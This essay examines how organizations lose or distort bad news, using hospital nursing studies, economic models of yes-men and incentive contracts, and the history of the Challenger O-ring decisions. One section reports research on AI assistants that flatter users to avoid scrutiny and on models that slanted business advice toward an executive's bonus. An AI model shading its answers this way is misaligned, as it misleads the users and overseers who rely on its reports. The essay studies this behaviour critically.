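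These nurses were committed to their work. Nine of the ten the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. By the calculation above, a nurse might reasonably say nothing even to a manager who listened. Fetching linen takes a few minutes and helps a patient immediately, while reporting the shortage takes more time away from patients and mostly helps other nurses on other days. Each problem is too small to be worth the trouble of reporting, but together they take up about 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that this lost nursing time costs a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year.

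Pride and custom also discouraged nurses from reporting problems. Seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle, and 70% of those interviewed believed that their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions alone. Most managers would admire an employee who never bothers them with problems. Tucker and Edmondson argue that an organization trying to learn needs a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and also tells the manager and the department responsible.

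There was still some fear. Nurses worried that asking for help would make them look incompetent, and for 42% of the problems they turned to people they were close to rather than to those best able to correct the cause. When one nurse did phone another unit's manager to explain that a new colleague had wrongly left a specialized intensive-care bed on the cancer ward, she began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

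However, the researchers also noticed that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were on the ward. Frightened nurses would presumably have been more guarded with a manager nearby, so much of this silence seems to have come from the lack of an easy occasion to speak. A manager who asked about the linen might have got an honest answer.

Working around problems may make reporting less likely over time. In Tucker and Edmondson's model, constant improvisation wears nurses out and leaves them less energy to pursue causes, so the same problems return. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi et al., 2025), a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 people, found that more silence and less voice went with more burnout, at a correlation of 0.36. A correlation cannot show which comes first, but Knoll describes a study that followed employees over time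 and found that silence, whether from fear or resignation, led to symptoms of burnout. Exhaustion and silence may well reinforce each other.

### Why better-led units recorded more errors

Most evidence on silence comes from asking people about it, because an outsider cannot easily see a concern nobody raised. This is a serious weakness. When the same person rates both the boss and their own silence, unhappiness at work could worsen both answers and make the link between bad bosses and silence look stronger than it is. Employees who fear their employer may also distrust a promise of confidentiality, so surveys could understate silence most in the organizations where it is worst. Morrison pointed out in a 2023 review that the standard questionnaires do not ask about raising misconduct, harassment or fraud. Researchers therefore know little about silence in scandals such as Enron's, where many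 employees reportedly knew about the company's shaky finances.

Tucker and Edmondson partly avoided these difficulties by watching what nurses did. An earlier hospital study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), shows how misleading people's own reports can be. Edmondson expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors. Trained investigators looked for errors in eight units over six months, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential written reports from staff. A separate survey asked staff about their unit and its nurse manager.

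Recorded error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and were higher in units with better-rated managers. The correlation between the error rate and the ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74. Either good managers somehow caused more errors, or their staff were more willing to reveal them.

Edmondson favored the second explanation, and the way each error was discovered gives it some support. Errors known only because staff reported them had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching ratings. For errors that also appeared in the chart review, which depends less on staff's willingness to speak, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. If better-led units had made many more mistakes, that correlation should have been stronger.

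A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one clear exception, the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". In the more open units, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers often wore scrubs instead of suits and talked about their own mistakes.

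With only eight units, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Edmondson also acknowledged that the study could not separate the errors staff made from those investigators detected, so we don't know which units were safest. A hospital director who saw only the totals would probably have praised the unit with 2.3 errors and investigated the one with 23.7.

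## How reports change as they pass up a hierarchy

When someone does report a problem, the person who hears it often lacks the authority to resolve it. The report then goes up through other managers, who each shorten or rewrite it. By the time it reaches the top, it may no longer contain the warning, even if everyone who handled it was honest.

### Loss at each level

In the 1960s Gordon Tullock, Anthony Downs and Oliver Williamson each argued that large hierarchies lose information or control at every level. The basic reason is that managers have limited time to read. Suppose a manager has five subordinates who each send a page a week. The manager can't forward all five pages, because the next manager up also gets reports from five people. If everyone condenses five pages into one, then after five rounds a single page stands for 3,125 pages written at the bottom. Williamson's *Hierarchical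 Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) uses losses that build up from level to level to explain why firms cannot grow indefinitely. A bigger firm needs more levels, and each one weakens the connection between the people in charge and the people doing the work.

If each level passes on a share *r* of what matters, the share left after *n* levels is

*r*ⁿ.

With *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 5, each manager passes on nine in ten important points, and about 59% reach the top. If managers passed on eight in ten, only 33% would reach the top. In a 2002 thesis on the limits of firm size, Canbäck observed that no American business then had more than ten levels. A report climbing all ten would change hands nine times, and at *r* = 0.9 it would keep 39% of its important points.

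The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because organizations often have more than one channel. If two independent channels each had a 59% chance of delivering a warning, at least one would deliver it 83% of the time. But real channels are seldom independent, and a second channel helps only if the recipient acts on what it reports. Crossrail's sponsors were slow to act on Jacobs's assessments.

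The formula is too optimistic in another respect, because it treats all information alike. Suppose each manager passes on 98% of the good news and 70% of the bad. After five levels, 90% of the good news remains but only 17% of the bad. A report that began with equal amounts of each would end up with more than five pieces of good news for every piece of bad, though no manager had done anything drastic. The same arithmetic would apply to NASA's levels of management or to a chain of AI agents, each summarizing the previous one's summary.

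### Leaning toward the listener

A report's meaning can also change without any loss of facts. In *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain*, Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) had 96 women students listen to a fairly neutral talk about legalizing marijuana. Each student then unexpectedly had to summarize it for a partner who said that noise had drowned out the recording. The partner was actually a taped voice, and had also said whether she was for or against legalization. Judges who knew nothing about the partner listened to each summary and guessed what the original speaker had thought.

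The summaries leaned toward the partner's view, and they leaned further the longer the delay between hearing the talk and summarizing it, which ranged from zero to about 12 minutes. But the researchers found no difference between summaries for the two kinds of partner in the number of arguments for and against legalization, so the slant was apparently in emphasis and wording. An auditor who checked only whether a manager's summary mentioned every problem could miss this kind of change.

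The students had little to gain by pleasing a stranger. In earlier experiments of this type, participants expected to compete in a speech contest whose sponsors had known views, so they had a reason to remember what the sponsors would like. Manis and colleagues removed the contest and still found the effect. It is less clear whether the students heard the talk differently or only retold it differently. Some learned their partner's opinion after the talk, too late to affect how they heard it. Their summaries, analyzed separately, showed no reliable slant toward that opinion, but with only 24 students in that group, the experiment could easily have missed one.

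All the students favored legalization, and the lean was stronger when their partner also favored it. Manis and colleagues suggest that a speaker's own opinion and the listener's may reinforce or partly offset each other. If so, a manager who hopes a project is on time and reports to someone who hopes the same is badly placed to summarize evidence of a delay.

In another experiment, listeners gave better ratings to speakers whose messages supported the listeners' views, even though it was clear that the speakers were relaying the messages and did not necessarily agree with them. Subordinates may therefore be right to expect a boss to like them less for bringing unwelcome news, even when the boss knows they are not responsible for it.

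### Ambition, trust and software projects

Subordinates usually have more at stake than these students did. William Read's 1962 study of managers in industrial firms compared subordinates' accounts of their problems with their superiors' beliefs about those problems. The more the subordinates wanted promotion, the less accurate their superiors' beliefs tended to be, especially when the subordinates did not trust the superior. In 1973, John Athanassiades also linked distortion in upward reports to subordinates' ambition and insecurity.

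Such studies cannot easily show that ambition causes distortion, because ambitious managers may take on more complicated work, which a superior would find harder to understand even if it were reported accurately. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts avoided part of this problem in 1974 by running experiments in which participants chose what to pass on to people above, beside or below them. Participants tended to favor good news when writing to superiors, and to withhold more bad news when they did not trust the recipient.

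The same behavior can occur in software projects, where a half-finished program may look much like a nearly finished one to anyone who isn't working on it. In a 2007 survey of project managers, Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace estimated that managers biased about 60% of their status reports, making projects look better than they were about twice as often as they made them look worse. Pessimistic reports can also benefit a manager, who may get more time or money by exaggerating the difficulties and will look better if the project then finishes early.

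Keil and others have also used role-playing experiments to study what makes people report a serious fault. Participants were more willing to report when the organization seemed to welcome bad news, and less willing when they could hide the fault from the person who needed to know. Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith (2009) surveyed project managers about the executives they reported to, and linked biased reporting to features of that relationship, including trust. These findings agree with the older studies, although being candid is much easier in a role-play than in a real meeting about a late project.

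### Paying people to agree

In these studies, it is hard to separate subordinates' worry about a boss's reaction from their calculations about pay and promotion. Economists can separate the two in a model by assuming that subordinates have no feelings about the boss. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that these subordinates may still tell their bosses what the bosses already think.

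In the model, a firm wants a worker to find something out, such as how long a repair will take. The firm cannot observe the effort this takes, so it would like to pay for accuracy. But if nobody else will learn the right answer in time, the manager can compare the worker's report only with the manager's own rough opinion. The firm therefore pays more when the report is close to that opinion.

Rewarding a worker for reports that match the manager's opinion works well while the worker doesn't know that opinion. The manager's opinion is an imperfect estimate of the truth, so the worker's best chance of matching it is to work hard and report honestly. Once the worker has a hint of the manager's opinion, honest reporting is no longer the best way to match it.

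Suppose the worker's investigation points to 12 weeks, with a typical error of one week. The manager's opinion has a typical error of two weeks. A chance remark suggests to the worker that the manager expects about 6 weeks, and this hint is itself off by about a week. When combining two estimates, each should count in inverse proportion to its squared error:

- As evidence about the repair, the investigation has a squared error of 1 and the hint has one of 5 (4 for the manager's error plus 1 for the hint's). The investigation gets five-sixths of the weight, and the best estimate is 11 weeks.
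- As evidence about the manager's opinion, the hint has a squared error of 1 and the investigation has one of 5 (1 plus the manager's 4). The hint gets five-sixths of the weight, and the report most likely to match is 7 weeks.

The worker who wants to be paid reports 7. A manager who believed this would be pleased that an independent investigation had nearly confirmed the original guess. Even a manager who knew exactly what the worker was doing could not recover the worker's finding exactly, because the report now contains the error in the hint. An estimate worked back from the 7 would typically be off by about five weeks.

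The firm could pay a flat wage, but that would remove the reason to work along with the reason to conform. Prendergast finds that firms may sometimes accept this and give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty. Firms are also likely to centralize more decisions than they otherwise would. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that under a better-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. The conflict between effort and honesty may therefore come from simple pay schemes, which are common, rather than from the situation itself.

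*Why Yes Men*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, raises a more practical objection. In this model, a boss should conceal any opinion until the last moment, but real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. The post suggests they do so because they have bosses too. If a senior executive judges managers partly by whether their subordinates agree with them, a manager has good reason to make sure the subordinates know what to say. The executive would then learn very little from agreement between levels.

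A manager may also have more innocent reasons to share an opinion. In *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013) model a manager whose information helps a worker search in the right place and avoid repeating work. Sharing can still backfire in their model, because a worker who knows the manager is already well informed has less reason to investigate.

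Nyman and Cummins's *Yes-Men in Tournaments* concludes that, among employees competing for promotion, conformity should be worst where the boss has firm views and the facts are slow to arrive. In Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men*, by contrast, a person whose information is of unknown quality may defy an instruction in order to seem talented. An organization could therefore have plenty of open disagreement and still get unreliable reports.

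### Conformity without a reward for agreement

A superior may also produce conformity just by checking some reports more carefully than others. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows this with a model of an AI assistant and a user. The user has a prior belief and does not know how reliable the assistant is on the topic. The company behind the assistant decides in advance how the assistant turns its evidence into answers, and wants the assistant to look as reliable as advertised. There is no reward for agreeing with the user.

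At first, the assistant exaggerates its disagreement with the user instead of flattering them. A more reliable source gives its own evidence more weight, so its answers are further from the user's belief. If the evidence lies 10 points from what the user expected, a source that gives it 80% of the weight will answer 8 points away, and a weaker source that gives it 40% will answer 4 points away. A weak assistant can therefore look stronger by exaggerating the difference. When the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company's best policy is to exaggerate. More frequent checking reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

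The result changes if the user checks surprising answers much more often than expected ones. A weak assistant's answers tend to be further from the truth, so checks hurt it, and it does better with answers that are less likely to be checked. Some of its answers therefore move closer to the user's belief than its evidence warrants. Many managers check reports this way. A manager who questions every estimate of a delay and accepts every "on track" may sincerely want the truth, but subordinates who are unsure of their work will learn that reporting a delay attracts questions.

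This model does not show that real assistants flatter users for this reason. Cheng and Reshidi describe other explanations, including that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer ones that agree with the user. That explanation is much closer to Prendergast's model, with the rater in place of the manager. AI models may also slant their answers when no one has stated an opinion. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes models whose business advice favored the bonus of the chief executive they reported to, despite instructions to be objective.

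### Paying for early warning

The yes-men model applies only when nobody learns the right answer in time to base pay on it. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) consider a project whose success or failure everyone will eventually see. An agent decides whether to work hard, and the principal cannot observe that choice. Partway through, the agent alone learns the project's chance of success, *x*, which is more likely to be high if the agent worked hard. The agent reports *x* to the principal, who responds before the project succeeds or fails. The principal and the agent each care only about their average gain, and the agent's pay cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

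If the principal cannot interfere with the project, an honest warning costs nothing. The best contract pays a bonus for success and ignores what the agent said along the way, so the agent has no reason to lie. The principal can still use the warning, perhaps by licensing another company's technology in case the project fails. The bonus has to be

Δ*k* / (E_H[*x*] − E_L[*x*]),

where Δ*k* is what hard work costs the agent, and E_H and E_L are averages with and without hard work. The less difference hard work makes to the chance of success, the larger the bonus must be.

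A canceled project can never earn the success bonus, so an agent with bad news would do better to hide it and hope the project succeeds. The principal must therefore pay the agent for reporting bad news. Suppose the principal cancels whenever the project's chance of success, *x*, is below a cutoff *z*. An agent whose project has exactly a *z* chance of success should be indifferent between stopping and continuing, so the payment for a canceled project must be *z* times the success bonus.

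This payment also goes to agents whose projects are failing because they did not work. Everyone below the cutoff now earns as much as someone exactly at it, so hard work makes less difference to pay. To restore the incentive, the principal must raise the success bonus to

Δ*k* / (E_H[max(*x*, *z*)] − E_L[max(*x*, *z*)]).

For example, suppose that hard work costs the agent $1,000, and that the principal gains $50,000 if the project succeeds and loses $50,000 if it fails. Without hard work, every chance of success from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With it, the likelihood of each value rises in proportion to *x*, and the average chance is two-thirds. The model then gives these results, with pay measured above the minimum:

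| Arrangement | Success bonus | Payment if canceled | Agent's average pay | Principal's average gain after pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard work, never cancel | $6,000 | – | $4,000 | $12,667 |
| Hard work, cancel below 50% | $12,000 | $6,000 | $8,500 | $12,333 |
| Hard work, cancel below 33% | $8,100 | $2,700 | $5,500 | $14,253 |
| No hard work, flat pay, cancel below 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $12,500 |

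The principal does best by cancelling a project only when its chance of success is below about one in three, even though this means continuing some projects that will probably fail and that lose money on average. Cancelling every project with less than a 50% chance more than doubles the agent's pay and leaves the principal slightly worse off than never asking for a warning. Under the lower cutoff, an agent who might have to continue with a 40% project has more reason to work for a better one.

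The principal will find it hard to keep to that cutoff, because by the time the agent reports a 40% chance of success, the hard work is done and continuing would lose the principal $10,000 on average before pay. If the agent expects the principal to cancel anyway, the cutoff is effectively 50% again, and the principal would rather not hear the news. Levitt and Snyder suggest letting the agent decide whether to continue. If the agent is paid $8,100 for success and $2,700 for cancellation, the agent will stop when the chance of success falls below one in three.

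All the contracts that motivate agents both to work hard and to give warnings pay less for an accurate warning than for success, but more than for a promise of success that ends in failure. Many organizations pay only for success. Crossrail's bonuses for opening each stage, for example, gave executives no obvious financial reason to announce a delay early.

A person might also hide bad news to keep a job. In *A Dynamic Model of Censorship*, Sun (2019) finds that an agent who must give something up to suppress bad news does so only when this significantly lengthens their tenure. If one piece of bad news would prove the agent incompetent, the agent always suppresses it while their reputation is high enough. In that case, an evaluator should be little reassured by hearing nothing bad about a highly regarded manager.

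The agents in these models feel neither fear nor embarrassment, so Levitt and Snyder's model shows that removing the awkwardness of giving bad news would not be enough to get it reported. Levitt and Snyder argue that bad news is not inherently hard to communicate, and that it becomes costly to obtain only when the principal's response hides how well the agent worked. That goes too far as a description of people, since Rosen and Tesser's participants hesitated to tell Glenn Lester bad news even though they had nothing to lose by telling him.

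Levitt and Snyder had too little data to test their predictions directly, so they relied on examples. One is the independent auditor, who can report a company's problems freely because the auditor didn't cause them. But an auditor who later realizes they missed a fraud has the same reason to keep quiet as anyone else who would have to report their own mistake.

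## Challenger: how O-ring damage came to be accepted

The agents in those models know that their news is bad, but the engineers and managers who found damage to the space shuttle's booster seals agreed each time that it was safe to fly. They had been finding such damage for more than four years when, on 28 January 1986, a joint in Challenger's right-hand booster failed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. The main public record is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers.

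### The joint and its two rings

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster held its solid fuel in four steel segments stacked end to end. At the joints between segments, called field joints, a tongue on one segment fitted into a U-shaped slot on the next. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint to keep the gas in, and putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. A different joint, also with two rings, attached the nozzle.

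When the booster ignited, the rising pressure would push the putty toward the primary ring, and the compressed air between them would force the ring into the gap it had to seal. If the primary ring leaked, the secondary ring would take over. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The company had calculated that pressure would tighten the joint, but the metal bent the other way and the gap opened by up to 0.052 inches, an effect engineers called joint rotation. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos, which a branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent up in January 1978 and January 1979. In the second, he warned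 that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal completely. The Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

In 1980 NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum. After further tests, Marshall dropped the "R" in December 1982, so the joint officially had no backup. NASA's rules required one, so headquarters waived the requirement on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, told the Commission that people thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Marshall's managers still believed that the secondary ring would work unless the parts happened to fit badly.

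### From no erosion to a failed seal

An O-ring was first damaged in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint. The readiness reviews for the next flight did not cover the damage, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol suspected that small holes in the putty had focused the gas into a jet.

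In February 1984 the tenth mission came back with O-ring erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. The company calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, a margin of about 5%. On 30 March NASA headquarters approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". It also ordered a formal review of the joints, which Thiokol did not complete until August 1985.

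A safety check caused some of the damage. After assembling a joint, workers pumped air between the rings to test for leaks. Putty could hold back the air and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, which let through more jets of hot gas. Only one of the first nine flights had a damaged ring in a field joint. After the pressure there reached 200, more than half did. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure increased. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but thought it more important to be sure the rings would seal.

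On 24 January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Soot got past the primary ring in two field joints, which engineers called blow-by, and for the first time a secondary ring showed signs of heat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said that the grease between the rings had turned black "just like coal". The blow-by worried him more than the earlier erosion. A jet of hot gas removes only a little rubber from a ring that has already sealed, but a ring that has not yet sealed erodes much faster and has to close the gap before too much of it is gone.

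Thiokol told Marshall in February that cold had made blow-by more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall's projects office heard an 18-page analysis, but headquarters received only one chart on the subject on 21 February, and it did not mention temperature.

Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real joint, the secondary ring had a good chance of sealing only during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

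The worst damage before the accident was in a nozzle joint that flew in April 1985. Thiokol took the joint apart on 25 June and found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had evidently never sealed. The secondary ring had also eroded, by 0.032 inches, but it had held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches assumed that the primary ring sealed.

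In July Mulloy imposed a launch constraint. By Marshall's definition, this should have stopped flights until someone fixed the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur, but Mulloy waived it for each of the next six flights. The reasoning was that the nozzle ring had been bad from the start and that the old leak test, at 100 pounds, had missed a fault that a 200-pound test would catch. Commissioner Sally Ride pointed out that if the prediction had failed for the nozzle, NASA should have doubted it for the field joints as well. Mulloy put no constraint on the field joints, where the backup ring was less reliable.

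Some engineers at Thiokol were by now alarmed. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to the company's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Thiokol set up a task force. On 19 August the company told NASA headquarters both that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical" and that it was safe to keep flying. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the task force's lack of support with the word "HELP!"

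According to Brian Russell of Thiokol, Marshall asked the company in December to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Russell wrote the request to close the O-ring problem, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew, an entry in the tracking system recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry a mistake by the people who ran the system. Because of the entry, the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review.

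### Each exception became the next standard

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces a cycle of five steps through this history. The damage found in February 1984 went through all five:

1. There was a signal of danger, in this case two eroded rings.
2. Someone acknowledged it officially. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall gave it a tracking number.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence and compared the predicted erosion with the laboratory test.
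4. An official act accepted the risk, at the readiness review of 30 March.
5. The shuttle flew, on 6 April, and came back with more heat damage.

This was dangerous because, in the third step, reviewers compared new damage with the damage they had accepted last time, and rarely with the original expectation that gas would not touch the rings.

| Damage | Reason for accepting it | What this made acceptable |
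|---|---|---|
| November 1981: 0.053 inches of erosion | Holes in the putty had focused the gas | Some erosion |
| February 1984: erosion in two joints | A ring could lose slightly more than the predicted maximum and still seal | Erosion up to a calculated limit |
| January 1985: soot past two primary rings in field joints | The exposure was brief and there was a second ring | Some gas getting past the primary ring |
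| April 1985: a nozzle ring that never sealed | A weak leak test had missed a bad ring | Flying on after a primary ring had failed, with a stronger test |

In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), a summary for wildland firefighters, Vaughan calls the first acceptance the critical one. Later decisions looked small and reasonable compared with it. The first acceptance also fits the five steps worst. The 1981 erosion did not go through a readiness review or get a tracking number, so the precedent seems to have formed before anyone officially set it.

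Vaughan also explains why the signals did not look alarming at the time. Some were mixed, since a flight with damage might be followed by several without any. The cold-weather damage of January 1985 was a weak signal because it followed three nights at around 20°F, which people in Florida did not expect to see again soon. Erosion later in 1985 was routine and occurred about as engineers predicted, so it seemed to confirm that they understood the joint. Engineers were also used to finding something to analyze and repair after every mission, and they could not have flown the shuttle at all if they had refused to fly after any surprise.

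Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, was less forgiving in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report. He disputed the claim that the joints had "a safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. He compared the joints to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, because the beam should not have cracked, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The formula for predicting erosion was also a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value.

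Feynman found a similar gap in estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring this below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

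Engineers also disagreed with one another about the risk. Marshall's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure for the shuttle's main engines, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. NASA's management estimated 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights could not show which estimate was right, as the next section explains.

### Why nobody above stopped it

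Normalization explains how the people working on the boosters came to accept the damage, but not why nobody else at NASA overruled them. Vaughan explains that with two further ideas, both set out in *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents.

The culture of production required NASA's engineers to back their recommendations with rigorous numbers, keep to the schedule, and follow a growing body of procedures. The schedule mattered because NASA had won money for the shuttle from Congress by promising that frequent flights would largely pay for it. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", as if testing were over. The agency still stopped for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for a long investigation of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

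An engineer with a bad feeling about the seals therefore had no good way to make the case. A feeling did not count as evidence in a readiness review, and the tests that might have produced data to support it would have interrupted the schedule. Anyone who had followed all the procedures could also feel that they had done everything possible for safety.

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure, and its dependence on others for information, can hide the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it, even if nobody conceals anything. NASA's readiness reviews went up through four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol (Level IV) reported to Marshall's project managers (Level III). Above them were Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager in Houston (Level II), and Jesse Moore, an associate administrator at headquarters (Level I). The upper levels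 could question what they heard, but their information came from the project group that had already accepted the risk. The internal safety office depended on the same organization for its funding and could not run its own tests.

Acceptance and structural secrecy reinforced each other. NASA required projects to log every flight anomaly and report it to Level II. Aldrich told the Commission that the booster project had stopped treating erosion as an anomaly, so it sent no reports. The system covered only unexpected problems, and the people closest to the joint had come to expect damage.

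Vaughan goes too far in writing that "everyone at the agency" knew about the problem. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said that anyone who knew in 1982 that the seal had no backup would have considered a design change urgent. John Young, who led the astronaut office, called it "the secret seal".

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The final discussion began at about 1 p.m. on 27 January, after strong winds had postponed the launch by a day. Lawrence Wear of NASA's Marshall center asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold forecast for the next morning. By 2:30 engineers in Utah had gathered to discuss it. The forecast low was 22°F, with about 26°F expected at launch time.

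Thiokol first raised its concerns on a call at 5:45, and the people listening understood them differently. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, testified to the Presidential Commission that he thought Thiokol wanted a delay. He suggested alerting Aldrich. Stanley Reinartz, Lovingood's superior, heard only some questions to look into and decided not to take the matter to Level II.

A second call began at 8:45, with 34 people at three sites. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is stiffer, and said using it was like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring took longer to seal, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to help. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

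This number came from the coldest previous flight, the one with the blackened grease. Even Thiokol's objection relied on what NASA had accepted before, since the company was proposing to stay within that range. Somebody on the line replied that soot had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify the effect of temperature.

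That night the managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The flight records also covered the flights without damage, which the Commission later added to the comparison. O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be a chance of about 1 in 300 that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage.

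The pattern is less striking than it looks, because the Commission's count evidently covers only field joints. Its table of flights also lists nozzle-joint damage on seven other warm missions. With those included, half of the warm flights had some damage, and the same result would occur by chance about one time in eleven. But Thiokol's concern was the field joints.

Mulloy said the data did not change the case for flying. NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and Thiokol was proposing one the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He added that with a 53°F limit, they might not be able to launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, declined to recommend a launch and then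 asked for five minutes to talk privately with colleagues.

They took about half an hour. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the booster's structures, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. The senior manager present, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that if it failed to seal, the secondary ring would be in position.

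Lund later told the Commission that contractors normally had to show Marshall that they were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could have proved that. Feynman told Boisjoly that a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them, since five of the joints held. A one-in-ten chance of failure would be a very good reason to wait for a warmer day, but it would not prove that the joint would fail.

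Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and read the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued with Mulloy and Reinartz for a delay while the line was muted. But Hardy remembered McDonald making only one remark on the open line, about the secondary ring, and took it as support for launching.

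Little of this went any higher. At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich to say that bad weather at sea might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the seals a Level III matter that Level III had resolved. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas was not in the chain that decided on launches and did not pass the concern on.

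Later that morning an inspection crew measured about 8°F on the lower part of the right-hand booster. No launch rule covered surface temperature, so the crew did not report the reading. Challenger took off with its joints at an estimated 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. Aldrich, Moore, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that with that information they would not have launched below 53°F. People say such things more readily after an accident, but a request from any one of them would have been enough to delay the launch by a day.

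### Communication, conformity or power

The Commission blamed flawed decision-making and poor communication. It criticized Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally, and concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer". This explanation fits the night before the launch well, but it fits the previous summer less well because headquarters was briefed on the seals in August 1985. The Commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, yet the shuttle flew five more times before the Challenger accident.

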